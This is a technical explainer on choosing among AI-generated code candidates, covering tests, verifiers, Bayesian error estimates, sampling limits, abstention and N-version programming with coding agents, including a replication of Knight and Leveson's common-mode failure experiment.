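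In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to run a few tests before ranking candidates. They used competition problems, chose among 64 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran the tests and the verifier on hardware with roughly equal rental costs.

| Method | Problems solved | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 6.3% | 23 |
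| Ten tests, then the most frequent program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then the verifier | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The ten tests removed more than 90% of the candidates, so the verifier had far fewer programs to check. They also removed wrong programs that the verifier had ranked too high. These programs looked almost the same as correct code but behaved differently when run. Some differed by one character, such as `/` (ordinary division) in place of `//` (division that rounds down). Others removed items from a list while looping over it.

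Most of the benefit of the combination came from the ten tests, and the verifier added only about one point. On HumanEval it made selection slightly worse, with 90.1% correct compared with 92.5% for the most frequent program. With a 14-billion-parameter generator on the competition problems, it added 2.3 points.

All these tests came from the same suites that defined correctness, so a correct program could never fail one, whereas it could fail a generated test. Orlanski and colleagues also studied only single-file Python programs. For a large project, setting up the software before the first test can take longer than running the test, which makes pruning with tests less attractive.

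### Required conditions and preferences

A weighted average can hide a serious failure. A patch that breaks existing behaviour can still get a high total if it is readable and has a high verifier score. Ramesh and Huang avoid this by separating required conditions from preferences. The system rejects any candidate that fails a required condition, whatever its other scores, and abstains if none remain.

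For code, their required conditions were that the program parses, imports its libraries and runs on one example. The preferences included test results, warnings from static analysis (which examines code without running it) and scores from other models. Each preference score lies between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these scores. With equal weights, this ranks candidates by the product of their scores. A candidate with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 (product 0.25) therefore ranks above one with 0.9 and 0.1 (product 0.09), although both average 0.5.

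On 25 tasks that test both correctness and security, the method raised Qwen3-Coder's joint score from 0.63 to 0.75. Qwen2.5-Coder's first samples were already good, and its score rose only from 0.762 to 0.775. A separate model chose the weights for each task, but equal weights did at least as well for three of the four generators. After the required conditions filtered out the broken programs, the remaining candidates had such similar preference scores that changing the weights rarely changed which one was selected.

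Adding weaker signals to a score can dilute the test results and make selection worse. On 150 LiveCodeBench problems, the programs that the full score selected from Qwen2.5-Coder passed 65.6% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 67.6% for programs selected only by the share of available tests they passed. The *R2E-Gym* rule largely avoids this problem because, after the shortlist, the verifier can't override a difference in test results.

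The generator can also use a failed requirement to identify what to repair. When Ramesh and Huang gave Qwen3-Coder a summary of the failed checks and let it revise its program once, its joint score rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and the abstention rate fell from 16% to 4%. The tasks it recovered had failed only because of missing imports.

### Returning to the default candidate

A selector can also default to the program the model would have written without selection. In *SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the default is the patch produced by always choosing the most probable next token. The system generates 15 more patches, removes those that fail validity checks, and scores the rest using tests and code analysis. It replaces the default only if another patch scores higher.

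On 389 faulty C programs, the default patch from a 1.3-billion-parameter model was correct 50 times. Choosing randomly among the 16 patches for each program gave a correct patch 41 times, because the additional patches were worse on average. The selector chose a correct patch 66 times, and a perfect selector would have done so 86 times.

The default sets a minimum for the selector's own score but not for correctness, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a floor below which the result cannot fall. If a wrong patch scores higher than a correct default, the system will choose the wrong patch. Requiring a clear margin would make this less likely. The study also used small models, and its security benchmark had only 16 tasks, so a single task changes that benchmark's result by more than six percentage points. The scoring used no learned verifier, but the same fallback would work with one.

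### Calling the verifier only at uncertain steps

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's individual actions while it works, whereas the methods so far check finished candidates. A 4-billion-parameter verifier scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier chooses among them.

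These are the results for the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, with cost relative to using no verifier:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Compare actions at every step, with the agent's own model as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Compare actions at every step, with an untrained small model as judge | 76.4% | 2.26 |
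| Compare actions only after a low score | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The last method compared alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. Its gain of 1.7 points is small relative to the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.4 points). With a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was again 1.7 points, at a cost of 1.13. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small verifier. Zou and colleagues also set the score threshold using tasks from the same benchmark. The method's cost saving over the other verification methods is much clearer than its improvement in success rate.

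The same idea applies to finished patches. If one candidate passes several more trusted tests than any other, a verifier that only breaks ties cannot change the choice. A developer can save compute by running the verifier only when the results are close.

### Estimating the probability of correctness

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, can combine the test result and the verifier's verdict into one estimate of how likely a candidate is to be correct. It requires data from similar past work on how often candidates are correct and how often correct and wrong candidates pass each check.

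Suppose that 40% of candidates are correct. The tests pass 95% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, and the verifier approves 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. In odds form, the calculation is

(0.40/0.60) × (0.95/0.30) × (0.80/0.30) ≈ 5.63

Odds of 5.63 to 1 are a probability of 5.63/6.63, or about 0.85. The test result alone would have given 0.68.

Out of 1,000 such candidates, the four possible outcomes are:

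| Tests | Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | approves | 304 | 54 | 0.85 |
| pass | rejects | 76 | 126 | 0.38 |
| fail | approves | 16 | 126 | 0.11 |
| fail | rejects | 4 | 294 | 0.01 |

When the tests pass but the verifier rejects, the two results almost cancel out, and the probability that the candidate is correct is about what it was before either check. When the tests fail, approval from this verifier isn't nearly enough to justify accepting the candidate. The table also shows that requiring both checks to pass rejects 96 of the 400 correct candidates.

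The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. They often don't, because a verifier trained on test results can repeat the tests' mistakes. The verifier is then more likely to accept a wrong candidate that passed the tests than one that failed them.

The next table keeps the overall approval rate for wrong candidates at 30% but changes the rate among the 180 wrong candidates that passed the tests. The figures for correct candidates stay the same.

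| Approval rate among wrong candidates that passed | Wrong candidates left | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 54 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 108 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 144 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 180 | 0.63 |

At 80%, the verifier adds nothing to the tests, because it approves right and wrong candidates equally often. At 100%, its approval lowers the probability that a candidate is correct, because it rejects only correct candidates. Its overall accuracy is the same in every row, so testing it on a general sample would not reveal the problem.

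This difference can change whether a candidate is accepted. Under the earlier acceptance rule, a 0.85 probability of being correct justifies using a candidate if the damage from a wrong program is less than about 5.6 times the benefit of a correct one. At 0.74, the limit is about 2.8 times.

A developer should therefore measure the verifier on candidates that have already passed the tests. Tests in the same suite also provide related evidence, and multiplying in a separate factor for each test would count that evidence many times. The figures of 95% and 30% avoid this because they describe the suite as a whole.

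### Choosing the order of checks

If every check is a strict pass-or-fail filter, the same candidates survive in any order, so the order affects only the total running time. The fastest order starts with the check that takes the least time per candidate rejected. Suppose a verifier takes 1 second per candidate and rejects 20%, while the tests take 10 seconds and reject 80%, whichever runs first. The verifier takes 1/0.2 = 5 seconds per rejection and the tests take 10/0.8 = 12.5, so the verifier goes first. The average time per candidate is then 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 seconds, compared with 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 seconds if the tests go first.

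Even a quick check is not worth running if it removes almost no candidates. When Orlanski and colleagues filtered candidates with a linter, a tool that looks for errors in the source text, it removed only 2.6% of them on average, and running it took more time than it saved the verifier.

Only a check that almost never rejects a correct program should remove candidates outright, no matter how fast it runs. Compilation and trusted regression tests usually meet this standard, but generated tests and verifier scores usually don't, so it is safer to use them for ranking. The verifier in the timing example may be the faster filter, but if it rejects a fifth of the correct programs, saving 1.2 seconds per candidate may not justify losing them.

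Later checks should catch what earlier ones miss. Suppose two verifiers approve correct programs equally often. The first rejects 70% of all wrong programs but only 40% of the wrong programs that pass the tests. The second rejects 60% and 55%, respectively. The second is better to use after the tests, despite its lower overall accuracy.

Checking code with a different model from the one that generated it might reduce shared errors, so Ramesh and Huang used a separate model to choose the scoring weights. When the generator chose its own weights instead, results were slightly better for three of the four models in the security experiment. However, the sample was small and the weights hardly affected the results, so this is little evidence about whether a generator can safely judge its own programs.

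For a patch to an existing project, these considerations suggest the following order:

1. Discard patches that don't compile or that fail a trusted regression test. If none remain, revise the patches or abstain.
2. Run the generated tests and rank the remaining patches by how many they pass.
3. Use the verifier to decide between patches with equal or nearly equal results.
4. If the verifier strongly disagrees with the tests, inspect the tests that separate the leading patches, since one of them may be toxic.
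5. Estimate the probability that the selected patch is correct, using error rates measured on patches that reached the same stage, and abstain if it is too low for the intended use.

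## Measuring the selector and deciding how many candidates to sample

To estimate the chance that a selected program is correct, a developer needs to know how often the selection procedure makes mistakes. They can find out by running it on candidates whose correctness they already know.

### Freezing the candidates

If two selectors each receive newly generated candidates, one may do better only because its candidates were better. The usual remedy is to generate the candidates once and reuse them:

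1. Choose tasks similar to the intended work and generate the same number of candidates for each.
2. Save the candidates and the results of every test that a selector may use.
3. Label each candidate as correct or wrong using held-out tests, and have people review a sample of those that pass.
4. Run every selector on the saved candidates without showing it the labels.
5. Compare the results with random choice and with a perfect selector.

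Some benchmarks have only one set of tests. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* splits each task's tests into a visible part for selection and a held-out part for scoring.

A frozen set of n candidates also shows how the selector would have done with fewer. Number the candidates by the selector's ranking, with 1 as the best. The candidate at rank i wins in a random group of k if it is in the group and the other k − 1 members all rank below it. For one task, the expected score is therefore

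best@k = sum of C(n−i, k−1) / C(n, k) over the ranks i of the correct candidates

Suppose there are five candidates, and the ones ranked first and fourth are correct. With k = 3, there are 10 possible groups. The selector picks the first-ranked candidate in 6 of them and never picks the fourth, so best@3 is 0.6. Random choice would score 0.4 and a perfect selector 0.9, so the selector recovers 40% of the gap between them. The formula works only if a candidate's rank doesn't depend on which others are in the group. That isn't true of CodeT and other methods that count agreement between candidates, so for those the developer has to rerun the selector on many random groups.

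### Counting errors

best@k describes the choice among candidates. A check that accepts or rejects them needs error rates as well. Suppose that a frozen set has 800 correct and 1,200 wrong candidates, and the check accepts 760 of the correct ones and 120 of the wrong ones. Its false-reject rate is 40/800, or 5%, and its false-accept rate is 120/1,200, or 10%. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is 120/880, or 13.6%. Papers sometimes call either of the last two figures a "false positive rate", so it is worth checking what the denominator is.

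The certainty of the results depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of candidates. Ten candidates for one task often share a fault, so they are not ten independent observations. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* therefore uses a bootstrap over tasks. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between two methods, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval.

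Comparing selectors task by task also reduces the uncertainty. If selector A is right and selector B wrong on 14 of 200 tasks, and the reverse is true on 6, A leads by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 8.3. Ignoring the pairing would roughly double the width of that interval. Even with pairing, 200 tasks are too few to be confident that A is better.

### An example from decompilation

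Decompilation reconstructs source code from a compiled program. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) generated 100 candidates for each compiled function and fixed the set before running any selector. They gave the model either assembly code (a readable form of the machine instructions) or pseudo-code from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. The table shows the percentage of functions for which the selected program passed the tests. The "most probable" rule, which Codex-S used, picks the program with the highest average probability per token.

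| Functions and input | Random | Most probable | Perfect | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pseudo-code | 68.2 | 73.3 | 92.7 | 21% |
| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0 | 55.0 | 80.4 | 24% |
| ExeBench (C functions from GitHub), assembly | 59.4 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 35% |

On ExeBench with pseudo-code, the most probable program was correct 70.4% of the time, barely better than the 69.5% for a random choice. A rule based on agreement between candidates, without running them, reached 72.5%. A rule that compiled the candidates and compared how they behaved when run reached 86.3%, close to the result of always picking a correct candidate when there is one.

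These percentages leave out functions for which no candidate compiled. That excluded 572 of the 1,000 ExeBench functions with assembly input, so a perfect selector would have succeeded on about 32% of all 1,000. The exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between selectors, but it greatly overstates the whole system's success rate.

The frozen sets also showed when to stop generating, because the perfect selector's score rose steeply over the first 20 or so candidates and levelled off between 60 and 80.

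### Why selection fails

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (October 2026) divides failures by cause: the selection rule wastes information in the test results, the tests give a correct and a wrong candidate identical results, or no candidate is correct.

To measure these causes separately, the researchers introduced a selector that always chooses the best pattern of passes and failures but picks at random among candidates that share it. In the earlier matrix of five programs, A, B and C fail only test 4, D passes everything, and E passes only test 1. Suppose A and B are correct, and C has a fault that none of the tests detects. The best choice from the matrix is then a random pick from A, B and C, which is right two times in three. Counting passes selects D, which is wrong, so the rule reduces the chance of a correct choice by 2/3 and the tests account for the remaining 1/3. If all five programs were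 wrong, neither a better rule nor better tests would help.

With 500 candidates per task on four benchmarks, CodeT scored 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points below the best possible selector using the same test results. That selector scored 5.4 to 18.6 points below perfect selection. Weak tests can therefore lower the score considerably more than a poor selection rule does, most clearly on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, the main problem was generation, since 57% of tasks had no correct candidate after 500 attempts.

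The effect of weak tests is also visible in results for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model with 50 candidates per task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Selected with generated tests | Selected with the benchmark's visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

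The last two columns used different selection rules, so the difference between them is not due to the tests alone. On BigCodeBench, the visible and held-out tests also came from the same suite, which probably favours the last column.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the selection rule makes poor use of the test results, the tests need better weighting, and if the tests don't separate the candidates, the developer needs new test inputs. If no candidate is correct, the developer needs to use a stronger model, clarify the task description or abstain from choosing a candidate.

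### How likely an accepted program is to be correct

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's programs for some task are correct and that the check accepts every correct program. If f is the false-accept rate, a random program is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted program is correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

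With f = 0.10, this is 0.91 for a task with p = 0.50, but only 0.34 for one with p = 0.05. The same check gives good evidence on the easier task but poor evidence on the harder one, because most of the programs it tests there are wrong.

Measured false-accept rates vary widely. Orlanski and colleagues found that a single test accepted 86.3% of one small model's wrong competition programs and 79.6% of another's. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that added tests cut the average false-accept rate in a sample of 300 problems from 8.27% to 2.11%. On a task with p = 0.05, an accepted program would be correct 39% of the time at the higher of those two averages and 71% at the lower. The lower average still hides some weak suites, since 27 of the 300 problems had rates above 5% even with the added tests.

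A developer who is unsure of f can repeat an evaluation with checks of different strengths. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this with artificial verifiers set to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. When p is 0.05, a program accepted by the strictest of these would have only a 17% chance of being correct.

### What more attempts add

Now suppose half the tasks have p = 0.50 and half have p = 0.05, with f = 0.10 for both. The system generates one program at a time and returns the first that passes, or nothing if it reaches its attempt limit. With a single attempt, it returns a correct program on (0.50 + 0.05)/2 = 27.5% of tasks and a wrong one on (0.05 + 0.095)/2 = 7.3%. With no limit, it always returns something, so the shares become (0.91 + 0.34)/2 = 62.7% correct and 37.3% wrong.

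Moving from one attempt to unlimited attempts adds 35.2 points of correct programs and 30.1 points of wrong ones. Even if generating programs is free, this is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong program is less than 35.2/30.1, or about 1.17, times the value of a correct one.

Intermediate limits do better. The last column below gives a threshold for the harm from a wrong program, as a multiple of the value of a correct one. Above that threshold, the attempts added since the previous row do more harm than good. The first row compares one attempt with none.

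| Attempts allowed | Correct returned | Wrong returned | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 7.3% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 40.9% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 54.0% | 22.3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 59.1% | 30.5% | 0.62 |
| No limit | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0.53 |

The early attempts mostly solve easy tasks. After ten attempts, almost every unsolved task is a hard one, where about two out of three accepted programs are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

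Across a mixture of tasks, the chance that an accepted program is correct falls with each attempt, because a long run of failures suggests that the task is hard, though on any single task the chance stays the same. In this example, the first program to pass is correct 79% of the time if it passes on the first attempt, 47% if on the fifth, and 35% if on the tenth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical reasoning, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false accept.

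### Inference Scaling FLaws and later work

The argument that false accepts limit repeated sampling became well known through *Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, November 2024), which argued that accuracy can keep improving through resampling only if the check is perfect. Stroebl and colleagues later expanded the paper and retitled it *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

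The researchers checked programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and used the stricter HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests to determine which were really correct. One HumanEval task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. A program from an older model, CodeGen-6B, also rounded those numbers down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. This limits what a weak model can gain from extra attempts. If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling until a program passes. This was true of several of the tested models when compared with GPT-4o. Wrong programs that passed also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than correct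 ones.

To find the best limit on attempts, the researchers generated 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and averaged the results for each limit. A correct program earned 1 point, returning no program earned 0, and a wrong program lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the setting. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Wrong programs became more common with more attempts for the same reason as in the two-task example, but the increase was much more gradual for some models than others, and the researchers could not explain why.

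The models are now old, so the exact limits shouldn't be applied to current ones. The experiments also used human-written tests, which were assumed never to reject a correct program. Model-written tests can reject correct programs, and the paper doesn't establish their effect. It also doesn't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which largely determines the best limit.

Later results for small numbers of attempts are more favourable. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Using visible tests to select among its attempts, the smaller model scored 77.8% against the larger model's 77.9% on MBPP+, 89.4% against 85.1% on HumanEval+, 27.5% against 27.1% on LiveCodeBench and 62.7% against 56.6% on BigCodeBench. This is consistent with the earlier limit, which rules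 out catching up only when the stronger model is far enough ahead. However, the system always returned a program, and wrong programs were not penalised. A penalty could change which model scores higher.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows when false accepts can safely be ignored. If f is the average false-accept rate across tasks, the success rate after N attempts is at most N × f lower than it would be with a check that has the same false-reject rate but never accepts a wrong program. For ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point when f = 0.1%, but when f = 10% the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

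### When the cheapest passing program is unsafe

A selection rule can also favour faulty programs if the fault makes them look better. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check for permission before acting, for example before writing a file. The models had to make each program cheaper to run without changing what it was allowed to do. A program can save money by reusing an earlier permission instead of checking again, but this is unsafe if someone has since revoked that permission.

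The researchers froze 432 sets of candidates, each containing the current program and two proposed replacements. The rule selected the cheapest program that passed a random subset of 24 public probes, which are test sequences that mix requests with permission changes. Hidden tests then checked whether the selected program did anything unauthorised.

A program that fails F of the 24 probes gets through a random subset of K with probability

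C(24 − F, K) / C(24, K)

An unsafe program that fails three probes passes a subset of 6 probes about 40% of the time and a subset of 12 about 11% of the time. If it passes and is the cheapest candidate, the rule selects it, even when a correct program is available.

Low cost and unsafe behaviour often went together. In a related experiment on programs that need a user's consent, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one also reduced the running cost. One program's running cost fell from 1,584 units to 396, but it carried out 15 unauthorised actions in the hidden tests. However, procedures that ran every public probe from the start ended with fully correct programs that cost about 43% less to run than the originals.

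Even when all 24 probes were run on the frozen sets, 14 of the 432 selections left an unsafe program in use. In those cases every candidate had failed, and the rule kept the current program anyway. Going back to the original, correct program instead made all 432 selections safe. The 14 cases came from only three series of rewrites, so they show how the failure happens but are weak evidence of how common it is. The programs were also small and ran in a controlled test environment.

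### Tests that the code has not seen

Code that a model has optimised against visible tests must also be checked with tests the model has not seen. A held-out test stops being held out once its result influences a change to the code, the selector or the number of attempts, so developers need a final set that they use only once.

Testing selected programs on new inputs of a familiar kind may not reveal all their errors. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules for granting permission partway through and then updated the scores of the stored programs. All 48 selected programs were correct on the updated test suite, but on tests that combined events in new ways, only 43 were correct and 3 were unsafe. One failing program handled each request correctly when tested separately, but it kept a shared record of permission changes, so checking one request could make an outdated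 permission for another look current.

Test results can also go out of date. A selector that still used scores from before the rule change kept an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 runs, although a correct one was available in every affected run. When the specification changes, developers should rerun the tests on stored candidates before selecting one.

### When to abstain

A system that abstains can leave the existing software running if it passes the current tests, return to an older version that does, or stop and ask a person. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule change that made every stored version invalid, including the original. The next round of rewriting produced a correct program in 23 of 24 runs. The other run took two rounds, and pausing avoided a round of unsafe operation.

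Without trusted tests, disagreement among candidates can be a warning. CodeRefuser, described in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), removes generated tests that appear invalid and groups the candidates by their outputs on the remaining tests. One version abstains if no group contains a large enough share of the candidates, and the other abstains if the entropy of the groups is too high. Entropy measures how evenly the candidates are spread across groups and is calculated as −Σ q ln q, where q is each group's share. Ten candidates in groups of 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, while groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 have an entropy of 1.37.

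CodeRefuser sets its thresholds on a separate set of calibration tasks. Like other methods that rely on agreement, neither version can detect a mistake that most of the programs share.

### A stopping rule

The frozen candidates can also supply a limit on the number of attempts:

1. Decide how much a wrong program would cost relative to the value of a correct one.
2. Shuffle the candidates for each task many times and, for each order, find the first one that the check accepts.
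3. For each attempt number, calculate how often a program first accepted at that point was correct.
4. Accept a program only while that share exceeds the earlier acceptance threshold, L/(G + L) for damage L and benefit G. After that, abstain.
5. Test the chosen limit on tasks that played no part in setting it.

In the two-task example, if damage and benefit are equal, the share must exceed 50%. It is 55% for a program first accepted on the fourth attempt and 47% on the fifth, so the limit is four, as found earlier. The compute needed for extra attempts can lower the limit further. On MBPP+, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved 93% of the gain from 50 attempts with just eight. Those eight took only 1.73 times as long as one attempt because the hardware generated them in parallel.

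If developers can recognise hard tasks in advance, they can get better results than by setting one sampling limit for every task. In the example, sampling without limit on the easier tasks and abstaining on the harder ones would return correct programs on 45.5% of all tasks and wrong ones on 4.5%. Developers could roughly separate the two groups using a record of how often the model succeeded on similar tasks.

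A system that generates all its candidates before selecting one needs to be measured separately, because more candidates can make its choice worse. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of programs per MBPP task from 20 to 200 while keeping the share of correct ones constant, the success rate of picking the program that passed the most tests fell from 70.8% to 68.6%. With more wrong programs in the set, it was more likely that one of them would pass more tests than any correct program. ACES-O, by contrast, did best with all 200.

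## Comparing independently written versions

A developer can also keep several candidates and check them against each other. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs from one specification. The system runs all of the programs on every input, and a voting component picks the output that most of them give. If only one program has a fault, the others outvote it. Few projects outside safety-critical fields tried this because paying several teams to write the same software was so expensive, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap.

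Two programs can't produce a majority vote, but a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both designs depend on having a safe way to stop. Developers can also compare versions before release, when there is time to investigate each disagreement.

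### Three versions and a vote

Suppose that each of three programs fails on a random input with probability p, and that the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong if exactly two programs fail, which has probability 3p²(1−p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The total is

3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, 34 times less often than one program. With p = 0.5, the vote fails as often as one program, and above 0.5 it fails more often.

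Independence requires that one program's failure on an input says nothing about whether another will fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how strong this condition is. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is p. For two programs chosen at random,

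probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and that 40% of programs fail on each of the remaining, hard inputs. Then p, the average failure rate of a single program, is 0.4%, and the independence formula predicts that a three-version vote will fail on 0.005% of inputs. But the vote fails on 35.2% of the hard inputs, or 0.35% of all inputs, so it prevents only 12% of a single program's failures. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, voting would raise the failure rate from 0.60% to 0.65%.

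A shared specification can create hard inputs of this kind. If a sentence in it is ambiguous, several authors may misread it in the same way, and their programs will all fail on the inputs that the misreading affects. Even a clear specification can require something that many people get wrong.

Using different development methods might help if the resulting programs tend to fail on different inputs. For two methods A and B, the probability that both programs fail is p_A × p_B plus the covariance of their θ values, which is higher when the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and finds that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely.

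### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Each student got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have led all the students to fix the same fault. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared its 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program.

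The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they failed independently, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. When separately produced programs fail on the same input, the failures are called *common-mode failures*.

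Knight and Leveson attributed the two shared faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove faults found in only one program more easily than shared ones. If so, programs that have passed their tests will share a larger proportion of their remaining faults.

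### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. They used five tools, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each combination made one attempt, and 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 didn't produce the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong answer.

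Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million shared inputs, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Shape of Code's reanalysis gives somewhat different counts for each language but also finds far more shared failures than independence predicts.

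The ratio of 429 observed common failures to 115 expected understates how closely the failures were related. The worst program fails so often that it would overlap with others by chance, which raises the expected count. Without that program, the published failure counts imply about 31 expected common failures, while the observed number stays at 429. The measure also counts an input only once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

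The main shared fault is in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right calculation finds the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle formed by the points has an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger.

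The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0), but their circumcircle has radius 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with the fault gives the opposite answer. The fault affects the answer only when the permitted radius lies between the two radii, so most inputs don't reveal it.

A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, as many of these did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A 95% chance of seeing it fail would require about 7,100 tests.

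Using different languages did not prevent the fault. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different coding tools helped only slightly. The failures matched exactly in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%).

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this description doesn't fit the circumcircle fault well. The specification requires a check of whether the points fit inside a circle, and the faulty programs check a different condition. A condition that compares angles is a better example of ambiguity. Two formulas for it are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the comparison has limited precision.

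### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The researchers conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice.

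One bad program accounts for much of this improvement. Its 10,469 failures are 56% of the total for all 48 programs. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and groups of three about 123, so voting removes 29% of failures instead of 66%. A program with its failure rate had only a 12% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests, so somewhat longer testing would almost certainly have removed it.

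The published totals also show which failures remain after the vote. They imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, the possible groups divide as follows:

| Members with the shared fault | Groups | Majority on the 419 inputs | Do the members disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,060 | right | no |
| 1 | 7,830 | right | yes |
| 2 | 4,590 | wrong | yes |
| 3 | 816 | wrong | no |

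The last two rows contain 5,406 of the 17,296 groups, or 31%. Multiplying that share by 419 failures gives 131, which is almost the whole average after voting. Only 46 other groups fail, each on ten inputs where one other pair of programs both fail. The remaining 11,844 groups have no failures.

Before voting, the shared fault caused about 157 of the 387 failures per program, and all other faults caused about 230. After voting, the shared fault still caused 131, and the others caused almost none. Voting works well against isolated faults but fails whenever two of the three programs have the same fault. The worst groups still fail on 419 inputs, as many as most of the faulty programs do alone.

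If the three programs had failed independently at the average rate, the formula would have predicted about 0.45 failures in a million. Adding more versions does little to close this gap. Groups of five would still average about 111 failures, because a fault present in 37.5% of all programs is often present in most of the programs in a small group.

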